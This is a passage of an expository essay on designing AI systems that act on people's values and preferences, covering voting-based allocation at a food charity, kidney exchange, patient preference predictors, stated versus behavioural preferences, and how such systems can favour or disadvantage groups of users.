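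The case for voting rests more on what participants told the researchers. All said that including several groups made the software and the charity seem fairer and more trustworthy, and eight became more sympathetic to the charity. But they were volunteers who had put hours into the project, and the study had no comparison group. One participant still called the software fair but trusted the charity less, because she had seen how little weight its staff gave to poverty, income and access to food. The staff had assumed that volunteers cared mostly about short drives, but learned that some gave recipients' needs equal weight.

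The charity now uses a simpler tool. According to Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing data for fairer food distribution*, a feature called Suggested Nonprofits grew out of research with Lee. It removes organizations that are closed or can't accept the food, then ranks the rest higher if they are nearby or haven't had a donation for a while. It leaves out local food insecurity because the data has gaps. The company's account does not mention models that vote. Dispatchers still decide, and Food Rescue Hero's *People over algorithms* gives examples of how they use information the software lacks, such as that a community centre's manager collects her daughter from school at 2:30 on Tuesdays.

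### Breaking ties between kidney patients

*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) gave people's values a much smaller role than the Pittsburgh study, where they determined the whole ranking. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. Software searches for the set of swaps, called a matching, that allows the most transplants. Often several matchings tie, and the researchers used the public's judgements to choose among them.

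The researchers first asked 100 people which facts about patients a policy should and should not consider. The most popular facts to consider were age, behaviour that affects health, and general health. Another 289 people then compared every possible pair of eight imaginary patients. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before their diagnosis, and were either otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. The researchers estimated a Bradley-Terry score for each type of patient from these comparisons. The young, healthy, light drinker scored 1, and the old, heavy drinker with cancer scored 0.003.

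The software then works in two steps:

1. It finds the largest possible number of transplants, Q, ignoring the scores.
2. Among matchings with at least Q transplants, it picks the one whose patients have the highest total score.

This order keeps the scores from reducing the number of people who get a kidney. The scores of the other seven types add up to only 0.48, so software that maximized the total score could choose a transplant for one young, healthy, light drinker over transplants for seven other people. Nobody in the survey had endorsed that, because participants had only chosen between one patient and another. Freedman and colleagues thought it would be wrong to use those answers to choose between two patients and three.

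The restriction does not protect individual patients. In five-year simulations, about 62% of patients found a match with or without the scores, but with them, the software matched the highest-scoring type nearly twice as often as the lowest. Nearly all the difference was among patients who were already hard to match because of their own or their donor's blood type. When the researchers replaced the scores with almost equal numbers that kept the same ranking, the results barely changed, so a small preference can have a large effect when it settles every tie. The researchers advise against using their scores in a real exchange without involving patients, donors, doctors and other experts.

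### Outvoted every time

A group that is in the minority on one decision is often in the minority on the next. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) studies what happens to such groups under a method from *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017). The 2017 paper used 18 million answers from 1.3 million people about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Its method estimates how much weight each person gives to the features of a case, averages those weights across people, and applies the average to every case.

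Feffer and colleagues imagined two groups, each with a single set of weights. In their model, a minority of 30% wins fewer than 30% of the disputes. It wins about 26% if the groups disagree about half of all cases, and about 13% if they disagree about five cases in six.

That assumes everyone is honest. If people can exaggerate, the majority can always report weights that cancel out the minority's influence. The minority can exaggerate too, and when the groups are similar in size and almost completely opposed, neither side ever settles on a strategy. Whenever both sides do settle, the majority wins every dispute.

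These results are about averaging weights, so they don't apply directly to the Pittsburgh votes. Borda can favour a compromise when there are many options, as it did with b. With only two options it is a majority vote, and the same people can lose each time. Lee and colleagues think it is virtually impossible to gain by misreporting to their system, because each model affects many unpredictable decisions. But a pantry's size is predictable, and a large pantry would benefit a little from every vote if its model favoured size.

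One alternative is to pick a person at random for each decision and follow that person's preferences. A 30% minority would then win about 30% of disputes, and nobody would have a reason to lie about their preferences. Economists have objected that this leaves too much to chance, and few people would want to decide ethical questions about self-driving cars this way. The method is easier to accept for a charity that distributes hundreds of donations a month, since the luck would mostly even out.

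Another option is to give each group a fixed share of the votes, as in Pittsburgh, so that a large group doesn't automatically outvote a small one. But people still have to settle who sets the shares. The Pittsburgh participants gave almost half the votes to three employees. A group with less than half the votes can still lose every choice between two options if the other groups vote together, and a minority that the designer didn't recognize as a group gets no share.

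### Who takes part

The Pittsburgh participants chose to take part, and people who respond to such invitations often differ from those who don't. All but one were white, and of the 16 who answered questions about their background, 14 had a bachelor's degree or higher. Only staff of the organizations that serve the food represented the people who eat it. The researchers thought the people who eat the food knew too little about how the service worked, and the charity had no contact details for them.

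This is a common problem. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*, interviewed 18 people who run projects of this kind. The interviewees relied heavily on existing relationships to find participants, and they had more trouble reaching people who are affected by a system but don't use it, such as patients whose doctors use a diagnostic tool. Changing the shares of the vote can't add the views of people who were never asked.

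People who do take part may have little say over the questions. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) reviewed 80 papers, interviewed 12 of their authors, and found that most projects consulted people about particular settings but left the main design decisions to the developers. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) describes a similar problem in San Francisco, where families rank schools and software assigns the places. A ranked list is a coarse record of what a family needs. The paper suggests that families could also help decide the priority rules, such as whether having a sibling at the school counts for more than living nearby.

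### Popular criteria and just ones

Even a perfectly representative vote can support an unfair rule. Most people in the kidney survey ranked light drinkers above heavy drinkers. This shows that the view is common, but not that someone who drank heavily deserves a smaller chance of a transplant. Boerstler and colleagues found that people's answers to hard kidney cases also change from one day to the next.

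Freedman and colleagues tried to keep out unacceptable criteria by first asking people which criteria should count. Most people rejected race, so the comparisons never included it. But this safeguard depends on majority opinion, and race might have passed in a more prejudiced population. A patient's criminal record did pass, since nine people said it should count and four said it should not. The researchers left it out only because they kept the three most popular criteria.

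Some limits therefore have to come from outside the vote, such as from anti-discrimination law or medical ethics. Limits can also guarantee a minimum to people who would otherwise keep losing. The food charity could promise that no eligible pantry will go more than six weeks without an offer, and let the models vote on everything else. As with Dana's Tuesdays, no score could override the promise. Somebody still has to choose the limits, and too many would leave little to vote on.

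Discussion can help with that choice. Feffer and colleagues cite research suggesting that voting works better when people also deliberate, because they can learn why others disagree. The Pittsburgh staff corrected a mistaken belief about volunteers just by seeing their models. But only five participants attended the group workshop, and most already agreed that food should go where need was greater. Lee and colleagues think that more polarized groups might need an open public forum, but have not tested one.

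### Several agreements instead of one

If people's values fall into distinct clusters, an average may represent nobody. Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, let people form groups and look for an agreement within each. Every person starts with a set of weights, a table of how well each option serves each value, and limits on how far they will move from either. The software then repeats three steps:

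1. It links people whose positions are close enough for both of them to accept.
2. It moves each person's position towards those of the people they are linked to, with a pull back towards their own original view.
3. It cuts any link between people who are now too far apart, and looks for new ones.

Eventually everyone in a linked group arrives at the same position. The pull back is stronger for the values a person cares about most. If ωᵢⱼ is person i's own weight on value j, and ωⱼ is the group's, the person's loss is

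Σⱼ [(ωⱼ − ωᵢⱼ) / (1 − ωᵢⱼ)]²

Moving someone from 0.6 to 0.5 on one value adds 0.063 to the loss, while moving someone from 0.2 to 0.3 adds only 0.016.

The researchers tried this with data from 876 people in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân, who had evaluated six energy policies. The strictest limits on movement split the participants into 45 groups, many with only one member. Looser limits gave eight groups, then three, then one. The researchers thought eight was the best compromise. One of those eight groups ranked becoming the country's sustainable energy provider first, and another ranked it last.

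The group agreements were closer to people's own values than those from earlier methods that produce a single agreement for everyone. This follows partly from the design, since smaller groups of similar people have less to compromise on, and putting each of the 876 people in a separate group would require no compromise at all. The researchers calculated the limits on how far people would have to move from the distances between their answers. They did not ask the residents how far they were willing to move or whether they accepted their group.

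Separate agreements work best when the rule can differ from place to place or person to person. The municipality could choose different energy projects for different villages, but it would have to make a single decision about whether to become the country's energy provider. Dana's employer could offer two rotas, one for workers who want more evening pay and one for those who want fixed nights off. If too few people chose the first, somebody would still have to decide who works Friday night.

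## Testing accuracy, and choosing what to test against

Dana has told her assistant that she would like about 4 shifts in 10 until she has her deposit. Before letting it answer for her, its designer can run two versions in the background while she keeps deciding for herself. One has learned from her past shifts, and the other works from her stated plan. The designer can score their answers against what Dana does, what she endorses once she has had time to think, or how well her life goes.

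Most tests use the match rate, the share of a person's later choices that a system predicts correctly. Suppose ten requests come in, and Dana accepts the first eight and declines the last two. When the designer asks her a week later, she says she should have accepted only the first four. The version trained on her record would have accepted requests 1 to 9, and the version given her plan, requests 1 to 5. For the last row of the table, imagine that thousands of people like Dana used one version or the other for six months.

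| Yardstick (invented figures) | Trained on her record | Given her plan |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with what she did | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Agreement with what she endorsed a week later | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Users' average life satisfaction after six months, out of 10 | 6.9 | 6.6 |

The ranking reverses between the first row and the second, then reverses again. Real results could come out in any order. For example, people whose assistants kept to their plans may have had more free evenings but missed their savings goals and worried about money.

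An assistant that accepted everything would have matched 8 of Dana's 10 choices, more than the version given her plan did. A match rate is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it to that of a simple default.

Later choices are the cheapest yardstick. To find out what people endorse, the designer has to ask, and the answers may depend on when and how. Measuring how lives go is the hardest, since nobody can live the same six months twice, so it takes a comparison between groups. Cunningham and colleagues reported that changes to a feed usually affect well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs roughly

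people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

With d = 0.05, that is about 6,300 people in each group.

### Thirteen lotteries and a written prompt

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, directly compared statements with behaviour. American adults recruited online each chose between two lotteries 13 times. They then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose for them, with their earlier choices on the screen and at least a minute to write. Finally, they made 13 new, similar choices, which the researchers used to score the agents without telling them. Each person's bonus depended on one randomly selected choice, which an agent might have made, so people had a reason to write a useful prompt.

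The researchers excluded six people who wrote nothing about their preferences in their prompts and 23 who had pasted text into theirs, leaving 267. For each person, they set up two Claude Opus 4.5 agents, one given the person's 13 choices and the other given the person's prompt. They also tried giving the agent less information, or a prompt that Claude had written from the person's choices.

| What the agent received | Match rate |
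|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two choices on easy questions | 68% |
| The person's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Giving the agent a person's choices instead of the prompt they wrote improved accuracy by a small but statistically significant amount. On average, the agent with the choices got about 9.6 of 13 questions right (74%), the agent with the prompt 9.2, and the agent with no personal information 8.5. A standard economic model of attitudes to risk, fitted to the same 13 choices, got 75% right, so a language model wasn't necessary for this task.

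Two choices were enough to match a prompt if they came from the harder questions. Easy questions were less useful, probably because most people answer them the same way whatever their attitude to risk.

Claude's prompts were more than six times as long as people's and mentioned expected value more often, while people wrote more about the highest prize and the chance of winning. Text can evidently carry nearly everything the agent learned from the choices, but people struggled to write such text. Claude's prompts summarised behaviour, however, so their success doesn't show that asking people works. The quality of the writing also mattered. Prompts written by GPT-5.4 were no more useful than people's own, though GPT-5.4 reached 74% when it used Claude's prompts. A designer could have software draft a description for the person to correct, though Ellis and Huang did not test this.

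Choices gave a higher match rate than prompts for 46% of participants, prompts gave a higher rate for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. The difference depended partly on a pattern that the economist Maurice Allais made famous. Someone may prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair only divides both probabilities by four, so under the standard theory of rational choice their preference should not change. People who showed no such patterns were about equally predictable from choices and prompts. Each additional pattern, out of a possible four, was associated with a drop of 4.1 percentage points in the match rate from prompts and 2.6 points in the rate from choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that people who show more of these patterns have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words.

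Participants also chose which agent would act for them. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the one that predicted them better, which is not significantly more than the 50% expected from guessing. Most chose the agent they believed was better, but they were often wrong. A settings page that lets Dana choose between "learn from my shifts" and "follow my instructions" would respect her wishes, but she might not pick the more accurate option.

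When the researchers gave an agent both the choices and the prompt and these pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. A company that replaced one model with another could therefore change how much its users' statements count without anyone deciding to.

Lotteries suit this kind of test because few people are tempted by a lottery they wish they could resist, and nobody else has a stake in the choice. What people choose next is therefore a reasonable measure of what they want. The earlier choices also had an advantage, since they were the same kind of evidence as the later choices used to measure accuracy. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that when people act on impulse or try to look good, their true preferences may be unclear, which makes an agent harder to evaluate.

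Two sample choices may not help as much in other settings. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients, generated from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. The treatments differed in expected survival, side effects on health, cost and the chance of living a long time. GPT-4's accuracy reached 70.5%, but it was only 53% with five sample choices and 64% with ten. In the kidney study by Dickerson and colleagues, giving language models 20 of a person's decisions improved their predictions of the others little or not at all. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions predicted 82% of forced choices correctly, so the decisions contained useful information that the language models failed to use.

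### Which emails people want help with

Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) were more critical of users' statements in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*. They had GPT-5 write 16 short scenarios about emails to a project manager, then checked the results themselves. Each email was urgent or not, took much or little effort to answer, came from a more or less important sender, and was routine or new. In one, a director needs updated percentages on a slide for a call in an hour. In another, the chief legal officer wants a long transition plan by the end of next month.

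Fifty people who handle email at work each saw 15 pairs of scenarios and picked the email they would rather have AI draft. They then ranked four factors by importance. Only effort significantly predicted their choices, with a correlation of about 0.6. Urgency ranked first in importance, but its correlation with their choices was about zero.

The researchers then turned these results into three scoring rules and counted how many of the 750 comparisons each rule predicted.

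| Rule | Urgency | Effort | Sender | Routine or new | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 57.7% |
| Equal | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 58.9% |
| Behavioural | 0% | 55% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 61.3% |

Lai and colleagues have too little evidence for their conclusion that designers should learn from how people use an assistant and not from settings pages that ask them when they want help. The behavioural rule got about 27 more comparisons right than the stated rule, and always giving the more common answer would have scored 55.2%. The researchers also tested the behavioural weights on the same comparisons they had used to derive them.

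The stated rule does not closely match what people stated, either. Participants ranked urgency and effort almost equally, at 2.06 and 2.18 on average (1 is the most important), but the rule gave urgency a third more weight. It also applied the same weights to everyone, so it did not test whether a person's own ranking predicts her choices.

People can express only some of their preferences by ranking four factors. Participants seemed to want help with urgent emails more when the emails were routine than when they were new, though this difference was not statistically significant. Someone with that preference could explain it in a sentence, but could not express it by ranking urgency first or last. The interviews used to build people's Bluesky feeds let them give that kind of detail.

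The choices were also hypothetical, since no participant received a draft or sent an email. Economists would normally class such choices as stated preferences. So the study compares two ways of asking people what they want, and finds that concrete choices predict other concrete choices a little better than a ranking does.

The most useful result may be that people explained their choices differently depending on when they were asked. When participants gave reasons right after a choice, they mentioned urgency 20% of the time, but 66% of them mentioned it when looking back at the end. The researchers suggest that urgent emails are stressful and so easier to remember, and that a deadline sounds more professional than wanting to avoid hard work. A designer who wants to know why people choose something should ask while they are choosing.

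### Patients who cannot answer

Doctors sometimes have to make decisions for a patient who is unconscious or has severe dementia. They can't observe the patient making a choice or ask what the patient wants. Few patients have left written instructions, and those instructions often don't cover what has happened. In many countries a relative then has to apply substituted judgment, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen.

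Researchers cannot check a relative's answer against what an unconscious patient wants, so they use imaginary scenarios. For example, they ask a healthy person whether she would want doctors to restart her heart if she were in a coma after a stroke, and separately ask her husband to predict her answer. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, drew on 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of people. Relatives and other representatives were right about 68% of the time. Representatives whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not improve accuracy.

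Later evidence is similar but varies between studies. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports agreement ranging from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. It also includes a 1994 study in which relatives were more accurate if they had discussed the patient's preferences.

Even a high accuracy figure can mislead. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* describes a test with 200 pairs, in which one question was whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment after a stroke.

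| | Patient wants the drug | Patient refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Relative predicts yes | 191 | 4 |
| Relative predicts no | 4 | 1 |

Relatives were right 96% of the time, but almost everybody wanted the drug. Of the five patients who would have refused it, relatives identified one. A statistic called kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

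Patients and relatives each said yes 97.5% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.975² + 0.025², or about 0.951. Kappa is then (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Across all four questions in the study, relatives agreed with patients 76.5% of the time, but kappa was never above 0.18.

### Predicting from other people's answers

Statistics might predict patients' wishes better than relatives, who are often wrong. Shalowitz and colleagues tested a single rule for everyone. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and doesn't want it otherwise. On the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and relatives 78.4%. Both figures are higher than 68%, probably because these scenarios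 were easier. The rule used no personal information about the patient, yet relatives were no more accurate despite years of living together.

In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more refined version, called a patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that large surveys would record people's treatment preferences in imaginary situations, along with facts such as their age, sex, education and religion. A model would then estimate what a patient with similar characteristics would want.

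More than a decade later, researchers built one with machine learning. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used data from 1,811 people in a Swiss survey of older adults to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. The team trained one model on demographic facts, one on information a hospital would probably have, and one on richer data about personal preferences. All three predicted people's answers better than their partners did, with accuracy of up to 70.6%.

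*Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* (Meier, Vilpert and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 65% of older adults in the same survey programme wanted resuscitation. A doctor who assumed by default that everyone did would be right about 65% of the time. The samples differ somewhat, but the best model seems to have improved on that guess by only about five percentage points.

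Meier and colleagues also found that most people based their answers on a mistaken estimate of survival. In Switzerland, fewer than 8% of 70-year-olds who receive resuscitation outside a hospital survive to go home. Only 9.3% of respondents chose the correct option, 25% or less. They were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse resuscitation, after adjustment for differences such as age and health. This is only a correlation, but the researchers cite earlier studies in which most patients declined resuscitation once someone had explained the odds.

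A model trained on the survey answers could predict them perfectly and still recommend a treatment that many patients would have refused if they had understood it. Developers could avoid some of this by explaining the odds to respondents before asking for their preferences. A model trained on the new answers would probably score worse against the original ones, even though it would be a better guide to what informed patients want.

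### Predicting from a person's own words

Critics of demographic prediction object that it treats a patient as a member of a group, and that even if 90% of people like her would refuse antibiotics, their reasons are not hers. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed training a language model on material from or about the individual patient, such as emails, medical records, interviews and questionnaires about values.

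There is still little evidence of how well this works. The Swiss model with richer personal data is similar in concept but used different methods. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. This figure can't be compared directly with the 68% for relatives because the participants and questions were different. The team also now presents the system as an aid to thinking, since it shows which values led to each recommendation and points out tensions between them.

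The title *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* suggests one objection to the predictor. If the patient said something relevant, doctors can use that without a prediction, and if she didn't, the model has nothing relevant to learn from. In an example from Earp and colleagues' reply to their critics, the model predicts that John would not want doctors to keep him alive if he could no longer communicate with his family. It cites a 1990 email in which John told Jack, whose father could not communicate after a stroke, that he himself would never want doctors to keep him alive in that state. The email is far better evidence than the prediction, which supports the objection, but perhaps nobody would have found it without the software. The model might also be able to combine many weaker clues into a useful prediction, though researchers would have to show that it can.

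Another objection is that the material may not reflect what a patient wants, since people polish their lives for social media and joke in messages. The ethics committee of the Italian society for anaesthesia and intensive care has warned against automatically treating digital traces as an expressed wish, according to *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making*. Earp and colleagues answer that people also try to look good when they plan their care with a doctor. They would let people decide in advance which sources a model may use, and would run the model on a local computer to protect their privacy. But for patients who never gave permission, they would either let a relative consent or use only public material, which protects the patient less.

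Preferences change as well. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. John's email might have been out of date by 1995.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that no test can fully settle whether a prediction of an incapacitated patient's wishes was right. She may have left no record of what she wanted, and doctors cannot ask her now. If they withhold treatment and she dies, they can never ask. If she recovers, she can answer, but the illness may have changed her views. Earp and colleagues suggest studying people who are about to lose the ability to decide, and comparing predictions with what they say shortly beforehand and, if they recover, afterwards. In the meantime, they would judge a predictor by whether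 it does better than relatives, who cannot offer certainty either.

A predictor that was only as accurate as relatives could still help patients who have no relatives, and could help relatives who dread deciding alone. Critics reply that a system so expensive to build and so reliant on private data should be much more accurate than relatives. Measuring accuracy can't settle this dispute on its own, because the two sides disagree about how accurate a predictor must be to justify the expense and the use of private data.

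### Should the best predictor decide?

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates substituted judgment into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that doctors should follow that decision. Better prediction helps answer the factual question but does not support the moral claim.

Relatives often reject the claim that decisions should follow the patient's preferences. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for a patient. Of these, 21 supported using a predictor, though a common view was that relatives should decide how to use it. The other five would not use one because they had gone by what was best for the patient. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of relatives and other representatives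 focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. Raising a predictor's accuracy from 70% to 95% would give these people no reason to change their minds.

In Dana's case too, predicting her behaviour accurately doesn't show that her behaviour should govern the assistant's decisions. An assistant that matched all her later choices would accept every shift she goes on to regret. Citing its match rate as proof assumes that her behaviour was the right thing to match. Testing against her later opinions would have the opposite bias, because it would tend to favour an assistant built on her statements. The designer has to justify the choice of test by what the assistant is for. Later choices are the right test for a forecast, but an assistant that acts for Dana should be judged mainly by what she endorses, with a check on whether her plans are making her life worse.

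The designer should also test whether Dana's statements affect the assistant's decisions. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) describes such a test for medical advice. The researchers gave four language models the same case with different statements from the patient, such as that quality of life mattered more than length of life, or with no stated preference. All four models acknowledged the patient's values, but their recommendations changed only modestly. For Dana's assistant, the designer could change "4 shifts in 10" to "8 in 10" and see whether it accepts more shifts. If it mentions her new plan but accepts no more shifts than before, her statement isn't affecting its decisions, even if it predicts her choices well.

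The choice between two versions matters only where they disagree, which in the invented example is on requests 6 to 9. Dana's own choices match the version trained on her record for three of those requests and the version given her plan for one, while her view a week later matches the version given her plan for all four. The designer can show her those four requests, without revealing which version gave which answer, and ask what she would want an assistant to do next time.

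## Checking who gains and who loses

Suppose a company offers Dana's assistant to 1,000 shift workers. The version that suits most of them may still make things worse for some. Relying on behaviour can put a group at a disadvantage because people sometimes act on biases they would reject if they stopped to think. Relying on statements can disadvantage people who find it harder than others to say what they want, or who seldom answer when asked.

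### Quick choices and group bias

Most people tend to favour members of their own group. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, argue that this tendency is stronger when people choose quickly, so software that learns from quick choices will be more biased than its users want. In their model, the probability that a user clicks on an item is

P(click) = 1 / (1 + exp[−u(1 − bg)])

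Here u is how much she really wants the item, and g is 0 if it comes from her own group and 1 if it comes from another. Her bias, b, is larger when she is in a hurry. Suppose u is 1. She clicks on an own-group item 73% of the time. If b is 0.2 when she takes her time, she clicks on an equally good item from another group 69% of the time. If b rises to 0.5 when she hurries, that falls to 62%. Software trained on her hurried clicks would conclude that she likes the second item much less, though she wants both equally. (The formula makes sense only when u is positive. If u were negative, bias would make her more likely to click on the other group's item.)

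Ranking can magnify a small bias. If two items differ by one percentage point in predicted clicks, the software still puts one above the other every time.

In the laboratory test, 981 Americans each chose four films from recommendations by strangers. The researchers randomly assigned the strangers' names, which signalled race and gender. Some participants had five minutes and a clock counting down in milliseconds, while others had 15 minutes and a slower clock. Rushed participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender belonged to their own group. For the others, the gap was about one point (the paper gives both 0.9 and 1.4). The researchers then trained a ranking model on each set of choices. The model trained on rushed choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places above the others, compared with about one place for the model trained on unhurried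 ones.

A second experiment, with 753 white men, gives the theory less support. Participants showed no significant favouritism whether or not they were in a hurry, but models trained on their choices ranked own-group recommendations 3.3 places higher when the choices were rushed and 1.9 places higher when they were not. Agan and colleagues explain that a model averages out the noise in individual choices, which can expose a bias too small to detect in the choices themselves. But a model can also learn a chance pattern and apply it consistently, so its rankings do not prove that the participants were biased. Either way, the recommenders who are ranked lower lose out. Agan (2025) registered a larger repeat under the same title, with 1,600 people in each of two experiments, one of which has a one-minute time limit.

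Biased rankings can also make people's choices more biased. In a third experiment, in which everyone was in a hurry, participants favoured own-group recommendations by 0.8 points when the films appeared in random order and by 4.3 points when a biased model had ordered them.

### Facebook's feed and its friend suggestions

Agan and colleagues then compared two rankings on Facebook. The News Feed learns from users' reactions to posts, and those reactions tend to be quick. People You May Know suggests new friends, a choice that users in a separate survey said they considered more carefully. Over Zoom, 662 American users shared their screens and rated how much they wanted to see the posts in their feeds. Research assistants recorded the apparent race of each person who had posted.

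| | News Feed | Friend suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| United States, same race | 1.19 places higher | No detectable gap |
| India, same religion | 1.11 places higher | No detectable gap |

The figures compare posts that users wanted equally, or suggested friends who were equally familiar to them. The American data rule out an advantage of more than about 0.2 places for suggested friends from the user's own group. The Indian study had only 200 participants and could not rule out an advantage of 0.8 places.

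Even a difference of one place in a list of 60 can matter. In the American feeds, own-group posts from the quarter that users least wanted to see ranked about as high as other groups' posts from the next quarter up. Own-group friends wrote 44.7% of the posts users most wanted, 50.5% of the first ten that Facebook showed them, and 59.9% of the ten that users had most recently reacted to or commented on.

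These results fit the theory but do not show that speed caused the difference. The two rankings differ in many ways, and the researchers used different questions for each, asking how much people wanted to see a post but only how familiar a suggested friend was. People may also be closer to friends of their own race, and Facebook could infer that closeness from their past activity. The gap remained for posts by people outside the user's family, but closer friendships could still explain it.

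Users' ratings showed almost no preference for posts by their own group. Agan and colleagues would therefore use a small sample of ratings to correct the ranking. A model would learn which kinds of posts people want more than their clicks suggest, and the platform would move those posts up without needing to list the groups in advance. This correction assumes that the ratings are unbiased and that enough people of every kind provide them. Without any ratings, a platform could compare quick actions, such as pausing on a post, with more deliberate ones, such as writing a comment.

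### The same goal, different instructions

People differ in how well they can tell software what they want. Imas, Lee and Misra, in *Agentic Interactions* (2026), had participants write instructions for AI agents that bargained over a used Toyota. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could buy one from a dealer for $22,000, so the agents were dividing $4,000. Participants could test their instructions as often as they liked. They all had the same goal, to get as much of that money as possible, so differences in taste should not have affected the results.

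The results varied at least as much as when people bargained for themselves. Participants' personal characteristics accounted for about 17% of the variation, although the agents had no information about them, and the content of the instructions accounted for about 63%. The researchers call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency". Gender and personality helped predict the results, sometimes in the opposite direction from when people bargained with each other. A designer therefore can't assume that people who do badly in face-to-face bargaining are the ones who will need help with an agent.

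Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) found that instructions had less effect. Agents built on the company's Claude models bought and sold real belongings for 69 of its employees. Employees who asked for aggressive bargaining did not get significantly better prices once the researchers accounted for their higher asking prices. Claude had interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes, and the answers shaped the agent's instructions. The interview may have reduced differences in how well people instructed their agents, but the participants were also a narrow group, and aggressiveness is only one part of a good instruction. A company could test whether the gap between groups is narrower with an interview than with a blank text box.

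Unequal results can also come from how a model responds to different users. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, asked 1,000 American adults to write requests for advice, then simulated a lifetime of following GPT-5.2's answers. Simulated wealth at 60 was about 5% higher when the requests came from men than when they came from women. People who knew more about finance and people who had already used AI for financial guidance had similar advantages.

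The model recommended that men put more of their money into shares. To find out why, the researchers took requests that did not mention gender and randomly added labels such as "I am a man". About two-thirds of the gap came from what men and women had written, and the other third from the label. The first part may be fair, because some women may have asked for safer investments. The second is harder to defend, since the requests were otherwise identical. Labels for race made essentially no difference.

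### Four answers from two hundred people

Suppose 800 of the assistant's 1,000 users are in group A and 200 are in group B, perhaps people who work in a second language. The company surveys everyone, and 10% of A and 2% of B answer. That gives 80 answers from A and 4 from B, so B makes up 20% of users but about 5% of the answers.

The usual correction is to weight each answer by the group's share of users divided by its share of answers:

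weight for A = 0.80 / (80/84) = 0.84

weight for B = 0.20 / (4/84) = 4.2

The answers now count as 67.2 from A and 16.8 from B, which restores the 80:20 split, but only four people in B responded. If half of A's respondents and three of B's four want fewer late shifts, the weighted result is 55% in favour. If one of those three changed her mind, the result would drop to 50%, while one person in A can move it by only one point. For B alone, three out of four is consistent with true support from 19% to 99%.

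Weighting also assumes that the four people who answered are like the 196 who didn't. If those four answered because they had the best English or the most free time, the company would be giving extra weight to the views of atypical members of B.

Getting more answers is better than giving extra weight to a few. Kim and colleagues' first round of interviews about news feeds produced 10 women and only 2 men. Weighting the sexes equally would have made each man count as much as five women. Instead, the researchers recruited again, accepting only men, and finished with ten of each. Dana's company could translate the survey, phone people in B or pay them for their time. If 20% of B answered, the company would have 40 answers. Until it has more answers, it should report B's result separately with its margin of error, so that nobody mistakes a weighted average for good evidence about B.

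### Hopes lowered by hardship

Some people ask for little because they have learned to expect little. Philosophers call such wants adaptive preferences. The usual example is the fox in the fable, who cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour.

Suppose an employer's software asks two workers how many evenings off they want each week. The first, whose requests have been refused for years, asks for one, while the second, who has just started, asks for three. The software gives both what they asked for, and both say they are satisfied. A test of accuracy or satisfaction would show nothing wrong. Behavioural data wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the first worker's record only shows what she did when she could get few evenings off.

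AI advice could lower people's hopes further. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) tested four leading models with male and female job candidates. The models recommended lower salary targets for the women. They also gave higher priority to flexibility and caregiving for women, and to pay and advancement for men. If a woman followed this advice and then told an employer's system what salary she expected, the system would record the model's assumption as her preference.

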